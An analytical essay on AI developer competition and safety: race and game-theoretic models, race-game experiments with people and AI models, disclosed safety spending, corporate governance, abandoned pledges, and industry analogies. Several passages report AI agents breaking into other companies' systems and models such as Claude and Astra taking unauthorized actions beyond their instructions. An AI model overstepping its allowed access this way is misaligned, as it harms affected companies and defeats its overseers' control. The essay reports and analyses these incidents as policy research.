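Giving every firm more computing power and other resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk when AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms have room to spend on safety as well as speed. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A government that restricted computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated market. It would have trouble telling whether its market was above the critical number, because that depends on how likely and how severe a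 catastrophe would be, and nobody has measured either.

UChicago Harris also reports that firms can gain by committing to a slower approach, if their rivals believe them. A public AI project that put safety first might similarly make private firms more careful. The model could explain why company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology it would restrict. They might want everyone to slow down but not want to do so alone.

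### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

Much of the pressure to hurry comes from first-mover advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes three sources of this advantage. A developer with more users collects more questions and corrections, which it can use to improve its model and attract still more users. A developer with a better model can use it to write code and do research for the next one. Customers also find it hard to leave an AI assistant that has learned their preferences and become part of their work.

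The first and third of these advantages come from releasing a model early, but the second comes from using it early inside the company, so a developer could hold a model back from customers for months and still increase its lead. A rule that delayed only public release would not affect this second advantage. It is also unclear how large the other two are. Askell and colleagues, as noted earlier, found some evidence that late entrants often do better, and frequent changes in which company has the best model suggest that many customers can still switch.

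Choi and colleagues study two firms over two periods. Each firm has an AI model that may be unsafe, and chooses whether to release it in the first period or wait. A safe model earns profits and benefits consumers. An unsafe one may cause a catastrophe, and the firm pays for only part of the harm. Releasing a model shows everyone whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one in the second period. A firm that waits can test its model, but the tests are imperfect. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. Developers build their models in similar ways, so if one firm's model is unsafe, the other's is more likely to be unsafe too.

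Suppose, with invented numbers, that the market will be worth $200m by July and that tests will settle every safety question by then. A firm that releases in January would lose $20m before July, because it can expect to pay more in damages than it makes from early sales. If both firms wait, they split the market and each earns $100m. If only one releases in January, it gets 70 percent of the market, or $140m, and earns $120m after the $20m loss, while its rival earns $60m. If both release in January, they split the market and each earns $80m. Each firm therefore does better by releasing early whatever the other does, and both end up with $80m instead of $100m. If a head start gave a firm only 55 percent of the market, releasing early would earn it $90m, and both would wait.

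The race to release first is worse when developers' models are similar. A head start takes customers from a rival only if the rival will later have a safe product to sell. A firm whose own model is safe has more reason to expect the rival's product to be safe too if the two models are similar.

But similarity between models can also make firms too slow to release them. If two models are nearly identical, each firm can learn almost everything it needs to know from the other's release, without taking the risk itself. When tests are poor, release is the best way to learn, and the two firms might earn more in total if both released. Each may still prefer to wait for the other to release first, so only one releases, or neither does.

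For a given first-mover advantage, the problem competition causes depends on the probability that a model is unsafe. When that probability is low, firms race. When it is higher, they wait for each other. When it is higher still, competition changes nothing, because neither firm would release early even if they could coordinate. On this account, firms race to the bottom when their products are probably safe. In some races, each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait. Choi and colleagues attribute these races to the fear of missing out.

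A single firm with no rivals can also release at the wrong time, because it ignores some of the costs and some of the benefits. Choi and colleagues find that its incentives match society's when

(harm the firm does not pay for) / (harm it pays for) = (consumers' benefit) / (firm's profit)

For example, suppose a safe model would earn $1bn in profit and give consumers another $2bn of benefit, while an unsafe one would do $30bn of harm. The right-hand side is 2, so the firm should pay for $10bn of the harm and leave $20bn unpaid. If it had to pay only $4bn, it would release a model with a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, because it would expect to gain $0.5bn while society would expect to lose $0.3bn. If it had to pay all $30bn, it would hold back a model with a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, even though society would expect to gain $1.35bn from its release. Full liability makes the firm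 too cautious here because it bears all the harm but receives only a third of the benefit.

When two firms compete, getting that ratio right is not enough, because each still gains by releasing before the other. Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing first-mover advantages and making models less alike. They accept that governments may have few ways to do either, and think direct regulation of risky releases may be necessary.

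The model relies heavily on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and stop the harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it would not hold for an AI model whose files anyone can download, or for one that had copied itself outside the developer's control.

### The prize and the shared danger

A developer might go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals, or because much of the danger it creates falls on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these two causes. Its model adds rivals to Gan's earlier work on how a developer divides its computing power.

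The race begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of the three developers chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, uses 5 percent for safety, and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, such as market leadership, and the others keep a smaller business.

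Arriving early makes a developer more likely to win but does not guarantee it. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. By the same formula, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would lower its chance of winning by about two percentage points if it had been level with two rivals before the delay.

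As in Gan's earlier model, slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. But a slower developer also spends more months at each level of capability, so dangerous systems are in use for longer. Under Gan's assumptions, the added knowledge reduces risk more than the longer exposure increases it. If all three developers took one month longer than at racing speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

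That may sound like a good bargain, but a developer acting alone would see it differently. An extra month costs it 2.75 percent of its expected payoff. Of this, 0.25 points come from being paid later and 2.5 points from worse odds of winning. The developer also counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the other two share the loss. The month therefore has to reduce the danger by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before the developer will accept it. Gan writes this condition as

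V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

V is the reduction in danger from one more month, N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth for each month it is delayed. κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 8.25 percent.

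If a common rule sets the same research share for every developer, none of them gains or loses a place, and all the danger counts. Another month of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the danger by at least 0.25 percent, so the developers would accept far more delay.

| Scenario | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 27.7 | 53% |
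| Four or five developers racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three developers, with speed irrelevant to the prize | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |

A common rule extends the period from 18 months to 69 and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 6 percent. Also requiring every developer to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety lowers the probability to 4.1 percent. Without a limit on speed, that requirement lowers the probability under racing only to 53.6 percent. Developers respond to the added safety by racing faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent.

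The common rule in the table is extremely strict, cutting capability research from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent. Progress continues mainly because total computing power doubles every six months. If a government would accept only a year's delay, the probability is still 47 percent (last row of the table).

The contest for the prize seems to matter more than the shared danger, but the size of its contribution depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, 91 percent of the improvement a common rule would bring. If each developer first takes full account of the danger it creates, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the improvement. The average of the contest's two shares is 65 percent. The two causes multiply each other, because a developer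 that counts only a third of the danger is three times as willing to take risks for the prize.

### Which assumptions Gan's result needs

None of these numbers is an estimate of what will happen. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumed that racing developers put 50 percent of their computing power into research, then calculated how strong the contest would have to be for them to do that. The model is therefore not evidence that developers will race at that speed.

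If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest explains 44 percent of it on average. The calculation does not work if the chance at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because a month's delay then prevents so little danger that developers would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize to win. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, although they did not cover this scenario, and Gan argues that the chance during a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

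The calculation also fails if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed. Each month at a dangerous level then carries more risk, so getting through it quickly has some value, and no strength of contest makes it best for developers to put only 50 percent of their computing power into research. But they still race, putting in 95 percent if the contest stays as strong as before.

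The conclusion depends most on safety research continuing to produce useful knowledge. If it produced none, delay would only add months of exposure to danger. Development under a common rule would then be no slower than in a race, and a government that imposed delay anyway would make a catastrophe more likely. Gan fitted the rate of learning to another judgment from the AI Futures Project, that a strict safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, so the 69-month figure depends on that judgment too.

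In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published all its capability research, none could get ahead and each would bear the whole effect of its work on the shared danger, so they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out. Publishing would also help foreign rivals, which the model does not include. The result also assumes that publishing causes no harm, such as helping criminals.

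### What people do in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines whether real people behave as these models predict. Pairs of participants played a race game for many rounds. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

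Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with AI models and set out its scoring rule in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In each round, the players share four points in proportion to their speed. An Unsafe player moves 1.5 steps, while a Safe player moves one step and gives up one point for safety.

| Your choice | Your points if your rival chooses Safe | Your points if your rival chooses Unsafe |
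|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

If Ana chooses Unsafe in the first round and Ben chooses Safe, Ana moves 1.5 steps and Ben moves one. They split four points in proportion to their speeds, so Ana gets 1.5/2.5 of the points, or 2.4, and Ben gets 1.6. Ben then loses one point for choosing Safe, which leaves him with 0.6.

The lead matters much more than the points. The game lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who has moved furthest by the end wins 100 points, or each player gets 50 if they are tied. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent that is fixed for each pair.

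If Ana and Ben both choose Safe for the next four rounds and the game ends, Ana wins by half a step with 106.4 points, and Ben finishes with 4.6. At the 60 percent maximum, Ana's single Unsafe choice gives her a 12 percent chance of losing all her points, so her expected total is about 94. If she had chosen Safe throughout, each would have had 55. But if Ben had caught up by choosing Unsafe once, they would have tied, and each could have expected about 49.

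Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent. Their appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. For a player who was level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

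The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest being ahead made little difference or slightly increased their willingness to choose it again. Since the researchers found these patterns after looking at the data, a new experiment would have to confirm them.

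### AI models in the same game

Pham and colleagues, including both original experimenters, ran the game with seven AI models in August 2026. They kept the two-player rules and added races with up to five players.

The researchers first checked whether the models understood the game, using 41 short questions about the rules, the points and the state of the race. Models that were good at reciting the rules often failed to track the race or calculate the expected payoff. Some also changed their choices when the researchers did the arithmetic for them or relabeled the same two options, and choices that depend on labels are poor evidence of a strategy.

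The AI models played differently from one another, and even two with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices could respond quite differently to a rival's move or to being behind. Adding players did not steadily increase or reduce Unsafe choices. Pham and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested, so the results are weak evidence of how a company would behave, or even of how the next version of the same model would play.

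Neither study can show that competition makes developers less safe, because every participant was competing. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but kept the race the same, and no participants developed AI alone. Testing the effect of competition would require a group without competitors, or at least groups with different numbers of human rivals.

The setback also falls only on the player who took the risk, so the game leaves out the shared danger in Gan's model and the outsiders who have most to lose from real AI. Unlike a player with two buttons and a few minutes, a firm has customers, lawyers, safety staff who can object or resign, and months to consider a decision. Still, the human experiment gives some reason to think that warnings about a risk will have limited effect on people in a race who can see a rival taking that risk.

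### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement concerns what a developer expects to happen if it stops. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, compares two simple games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to stop will not hold without enforcement. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to stop if it is confident that the other will, but races if it is not. The essay shows that the probability of catastrophe can turn one game into the other. Write W for the gain from winning with a safe AI and D for the loss from a catastrophe. A side that could build alone gains from doing so only if the probability is below

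W/(W + D)

Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If racing carries more than a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, stopping together is stable because no developer gains by racing alone. If the risk is lower, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by racing even though all would be better off stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed, and also finds that permanent racing can be sustained when the risk is low but not when it is high.

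A stag hunt helps explain why firms might race for a prize of negative value. Stopping is stable in this game, but so is racing if each side expects the other to race, even though both would rather stop. Two developers facing the same risk could therefore either race or stop, depending on what each believes about the other. Developers may also disagree about the risk, and one that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely will want to race whatever its rivals do.

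The models also differ on what happens when one developer slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals respond by slowing down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and a small prize can make rivals speed up. In that model's main scenario, if one developer almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule would achieve. *Who's Driving?* (Young 2025) is more optimistic because shared safety work in its model becomes more valuable as more developers join. For example, a shared collection of known attacks is more useful when more companies contribute. With the right arrangements, taking part can be each developer's best choice whatever the others do. This is plausible for safety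 research that developers can share, but less plausible for delay, because each developer loses time by delaying.

Advice about the number of developers depends on what the researcher holds constant. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount of resources among more firms. Gan gives each new developer its own computing power but, in the main version of the model, keeps the total danger the same at any given speed. If each new developer adds its own danger, developers may race less hard once there are more than three. Even then, total risk rose with each added developer in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers. These results support some concern about a crowded market, but they do not show that a merger would make AI safer, because neither model includes the higher prices or political power that could come with having fewer companies.

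Most of these models also leave out the possibility that safety attracts customers. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, precautions only slow a team down. Gan's developers serve customers, but the revenue does not affect their decisions. Tsoy found that businesses will pay for an AI system that makes fewer costly mistakes, and Amodei claims that safety practices help Anthropic recruit. If either effect is large, a careful developer regains some of what it loses by moving more slowly.

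The effect could stop a race. In the invented two-firm example, releasing in January paid because it won 70 percent of the market. Suppose some customers would wait for the better-tested July model, and this cut the early firm's share to 55 percent. A firm would then earn $90m by releasing early and $100m by waiting, so both firms would wait without any agreement or rule. But customers would wait only for improvements that they can see and that benefit them, so their willingness to wait would do little to protect outsiders.

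## What do developers spend on safety, and does competition move it?

Gan's race model assumes that every developer spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety. No frontier developer appears to publish its total safety spending, so outsiders cannot check that number against real firms. Developers do announce changes, such as moving staff between teams or delaying a model by a few weeks. Most of these announcements came in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

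### What the published figures measure

The most direct figure for computing power is OpenAI's shift of 5 to 10 percent from training to safety work, including monitoring. The company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave the figure to MIT Technology Review in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The figure describes a change, so it does not show how much computing power OpenAI now uses for safety. It is also unclear what it is a percentage of. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power, with 60 going to training and 3 to safety. Safety would end up with 8 to 13 units if OpenAI moved 5 to 10 percent of the total, but only 6 to 9 if it moved 5 to 10 percent of the units used for training.

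Including monitoring makes the figure harder to interpret. The cost of OpenAI's new monitoring system grows with the amount of work it covers, so a developer that runs more risky training will spend more on monitoring. Spending could therefore rise because the company has become more careful or because its work has become more dangerous. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the system, according to The Next Web.

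Anthropic has published staff numbers. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that by November 2026 it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train models and run them for customers. At that point it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It is hard to tell how large a change this is without knowing the size of the teams they left and joined. It is also unclear whether the total includes any of the roughly 150 product engineers Anthropic moved earlier.

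The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model is easier to verify, but its cost is harder to estimate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8bn, or about $1.3bn a week. Assuming, purely for illustration, that the next model would raise revenue by 20 percent, the delay would cost about $1.6bn in sales. The true cost could be lower, because the staff and chips can do other work during the delay. It could be much higher if a rival used the time to take Anthropic's customers.

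The delay also looks smaller next to the company's overall speed. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a developer that stopped all work for six weeks would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in about 92.

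Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published anything comparable. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in August 2024 that its team working on the safety of advanced AI had grown by 39 percent the previous year and 37 percent so far that year. These growth rates mean little without the size of the team, and they are more than two years old.

Independent ratings cover more companies but don't measure spending. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of specialists to grade developers on areas such as testing, published policies and whistleblower protections. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. None scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a firm that does good safety work without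 publishing it can score badly. Still, the gap between five firms competing in the same market suggests that competition leaves managers some choice about how careful to be.

### Why "safety" is hard to audit

Safety spending is hard to total because US rules require listed companies to report their research and development costs but have no category for safety, and because much of the work has more than one purpose. For example, Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. This protects the public from whoever might steal them, but Mathur reports that Anthropic also plans to use such clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets, which any company would want to do. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of those repairs may have prevented a disaster, and others were probably ordinary maintenance.

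An engineer might train a coding agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Customers want this because it protects their data, and outsiders benefit because the agent is harder for criminals to hijack. An auditor would have to decide how much of the engineer's salary to count as safety spending, and even the company may not know how much of this work it would have done for its customers alone.

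Developers can also change how they label work when a rule depends on the label. If a law required developers to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety, as in one of Gan's scenarios, a developer could meet much of the requirement by relabeling work it already does. Mowshowitz sees a similar problem in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it, and he worries that developers could game compulsory risk reports in the same way.

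Narrower measures would be easier to audit. An inspector with access to OpenAI's logs could check Chen's statement that the company now monitors all its training runs. The inspector could also count the days between the end of a model's training and its first internal use, or record how often executives turned down a safety team's request for computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. But Mowshowitz reports that they have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

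### Who decides at Anthropic

Executives make many of these decisions one request at a time. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start their projects. A developer's safety budget therefore depends partly on who can appoint, overrule or dismiss those executives.

Anthropic described its voting arrangements in the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders jointly control Founder LLC, which holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to cast those votes, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders, including public investors, on these matters.

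A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and are supposed to bring expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to appoint directors willing to do so. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and thinks the trustees look better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

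Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This protects directors who choose to spend more on safety than shareholders would like, but does little to make them do so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, so an outsider harmed by Claude could not use this law to sue Anthropic for testing it too little. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue generally need to hold about $2m of stock between them.

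Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that it may make decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence that Anthropic will make large sacrifices. Mowshowitz finds evidence against this in other passages. On his reading, Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but does not commit to slowing down unless the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own AI research.

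A month later Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else, which investors could not have predicted from the prospectus alone. The founders had enough votes to do this even if public shareholders objected, but the company still needs revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn, against $131bn in cash. Most of the difference will have to come from customers or new investors.

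### How OpenAI's structure compares

OpenAI's history shows that a board can have the formal power to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which had no duty to increase profits, dismissed Sam Altman. He returned as chief executive five days later after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who owned valuable equity, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Two of the three remaining directors who had voted to remove him then resigned. Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. But Anthropic's employees also own equity and could also threaten to leave, so its trustees might hesitate to use their powers.

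OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation too, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. To get approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the Foundation can also stop a release. These conditions are stricter on paper than Anthropic's duty to balance different interests, but nearly the same people sat on both of OpenAI's boards when it reorganised, so they were largely supervising themselves.

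Day-to-day control of safety work may matter more than either board. *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog Intelligibberish, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's safety staff now answer to Chen, who also runs research. If so, Chen can move computing power to safety quickly, as he says he has done. But he also has to choose between safety and the research he is presumably judged on, and no independent executive argues for safety.

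### Promises that gave way

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It formed the Superalignment team to do the work. Fortune (2024) reported that executives turned down the team's requests for computing power, which prevented the team from testing its more ambitious ideas. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

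Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have been less generous than it sounds, because it covered only computing power secured by mid-2023. If that was 100 units a year, the promised 20 percent would be 20 units a year, which is only 2 percent of a later total of 1,000.

Leike's account suggests that commercial work crowded out safety. It does not show that competition was responsible, since a monopolist would also be tempted to use scarce chips for products. OpenAI had also nearly collapsed in November 2023, midway through the team's short existence. Fortune relied on people close to the team, and the executives it named did not respond.

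The Irish Times describes an episode more clearly linked to a rival. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's model in independent tests, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. People close to the company told the newspaper that in recent months researchers who did not work on language models had often been refused computing power or given too little. Chen rejected this account and said long-term research still received most of OpenAI's computing power. If the sources are right, pressure from rivals can change how OpenAI allocates computing power. But the teams that complained of neglect included those making image and video generators, so this doesn't show that safety work lost computing power.

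In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. Semafor, a news site, reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic wrote its rivals' position into the policy, so we don't have to infer from the timing that competition changed what it was willing to promise. The change doesn't show that Anthropic went on to do less for safety.

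Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the pledge remained in place while Anthropic's valuation rose from $4bn to $183bn, and was gone at $380bn. The post acknowledges that the dates cannot establish a cause. Anthropic was growing so fast that any change it made in 2026 would have come at a record valuation.

Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. One test in Meta's 2025 framework is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model counts as less dangerous if a rival's model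 can already do the same thing.

These clauses have a reasonable justification. If criminals can already get almost all the help they need from one company's model, another company's safeguard will prevent few crimes and still annoy its customers. But the least careful developer could then lower the standard for everyone, because each developer that drops a safeguard gives the rest less reason to keep theirs. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

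### Delays and restricted releases

Developers also delay releases for safety reasons. According to mtslive's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared malicious use, and spent seven months on alignment testing for GPT-4. Few rivals were close behind at the time. In February 2025, shortly before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg, reports that he ordered more tests even though rivals were rushing out their own models and he was closing a large funding round. After almost a week, the team decided the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

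A seven-month delay with few rivals and a one-week delay with several are what the race models would predict, but the two cases involve different companies, models and worries. The pattern also did not hold in 2026, when competition was at least as strong but delays grew longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its two-week training pause that August to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that its own guardrails made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic later paused some training too, after Claude had taken unauthorized actions.

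The events at OpenAI give some evidence about cause because its rivals stayed the same throughout. Newsroom America cites a New York Times report that employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not monitoring its models properly during training. OpenAI expanded the monitoring only after the break-in. Competition cannot have made the extra monitoring impossible, since OpenAI found the computing power for it after a public disaster. But competition may have made the warnings easier to ignore, and it seems to limit how far OpenAI will go now. Chen said the company would not let itself fall far behind the frontier.

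OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost it more than a two-week pause would have. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behaviour. A decision like this benefits outsiders, but a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and OpenAI was already facing lawsuits and a federal investigation.

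The same doubt applies to restricted releases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. Both companies gave up sales, but a developer short of chips loses less by turning customers away, and it can often charge a few large clients more than the public.

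Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei was prepared to extend it. Investors did not seem to mind, as WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. If a reputation for caution raises the share price, some restraint pays for itself. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and the rise could have had many other causes.

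Amodei presents such decisions as part of a "Race to the Top", and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Some of the record fits his account. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks within eight months. In September 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. But governments were also pressing for such frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. To separate the influence of competition from that of governments, a researcher would need to know whether rivals copied practices sooner when job candidates mentioned them.

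Mowshowitz has two objections to Amodei's account. The first is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence other developers, which encourages those developers to go faster. The second is that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a safety practice that had little to do with their choice of employer, giving rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would favour it. The technology editor Albergotti (2025) disagreed in a column, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging the company's leaders sincere. Their sincerity matters less than whether they would act the same way when doing so became expensive, which nobody outside the company can observe yet.

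### Car inspections, credit ratings and airlines

The evidence from AI covers a few companies and episodes. Economists have measured the effect of competition much better in older industries, where they can compare thousands of decisions.

Vehicle-emissions testing is the closest match to the outsider problem. In New York State, car owners choose and pay a private garage to test their cars. The owner wants to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages to compare garages with many and few competitors nearby, allowing for differences between the cars. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer after failing a car. Competitors were not randomly assigned, so other differences between neighbourhoods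 could explain part of the result. But the loss of customers is direct evidence of how competition would put pressure on garages to pass cars.

This finding applies most directly to companies that test AI models for a fee. If developers can choose their own evaluators, a strict one may lose work to a lenient one. The finding applies less well to AI developers, because they can compete on price and quality. New York restricted the price of a test, so garages had few ways to attract customers other than leniency. The harm from a wrongly passed car is also spread across many people and goes unnoticed, while a company that gets hacked has a strong reason to complain.

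Evidence on credit ratings is more divided. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay. Standard & Poor's and Moody's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, increased its share from about a tenth of ratings to about a third in the decade before 2007. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that the two older agencies gave more favourable ratings in industries where Fitch had gained more share, and that their ratings there became worse at predicting which companies would default. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. Comparisons between AI developers could have the same problem, since those under the most competitive pressure may also differ from the others in many other ways.

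Airlines show that safety can improve under competition. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and competition increased sharply, yet accident rates continued to fall. The government still regulated safety, so airlines could not legally compete by skipping required maintenance. But *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), which followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, found that less profitable airlines later had more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers.

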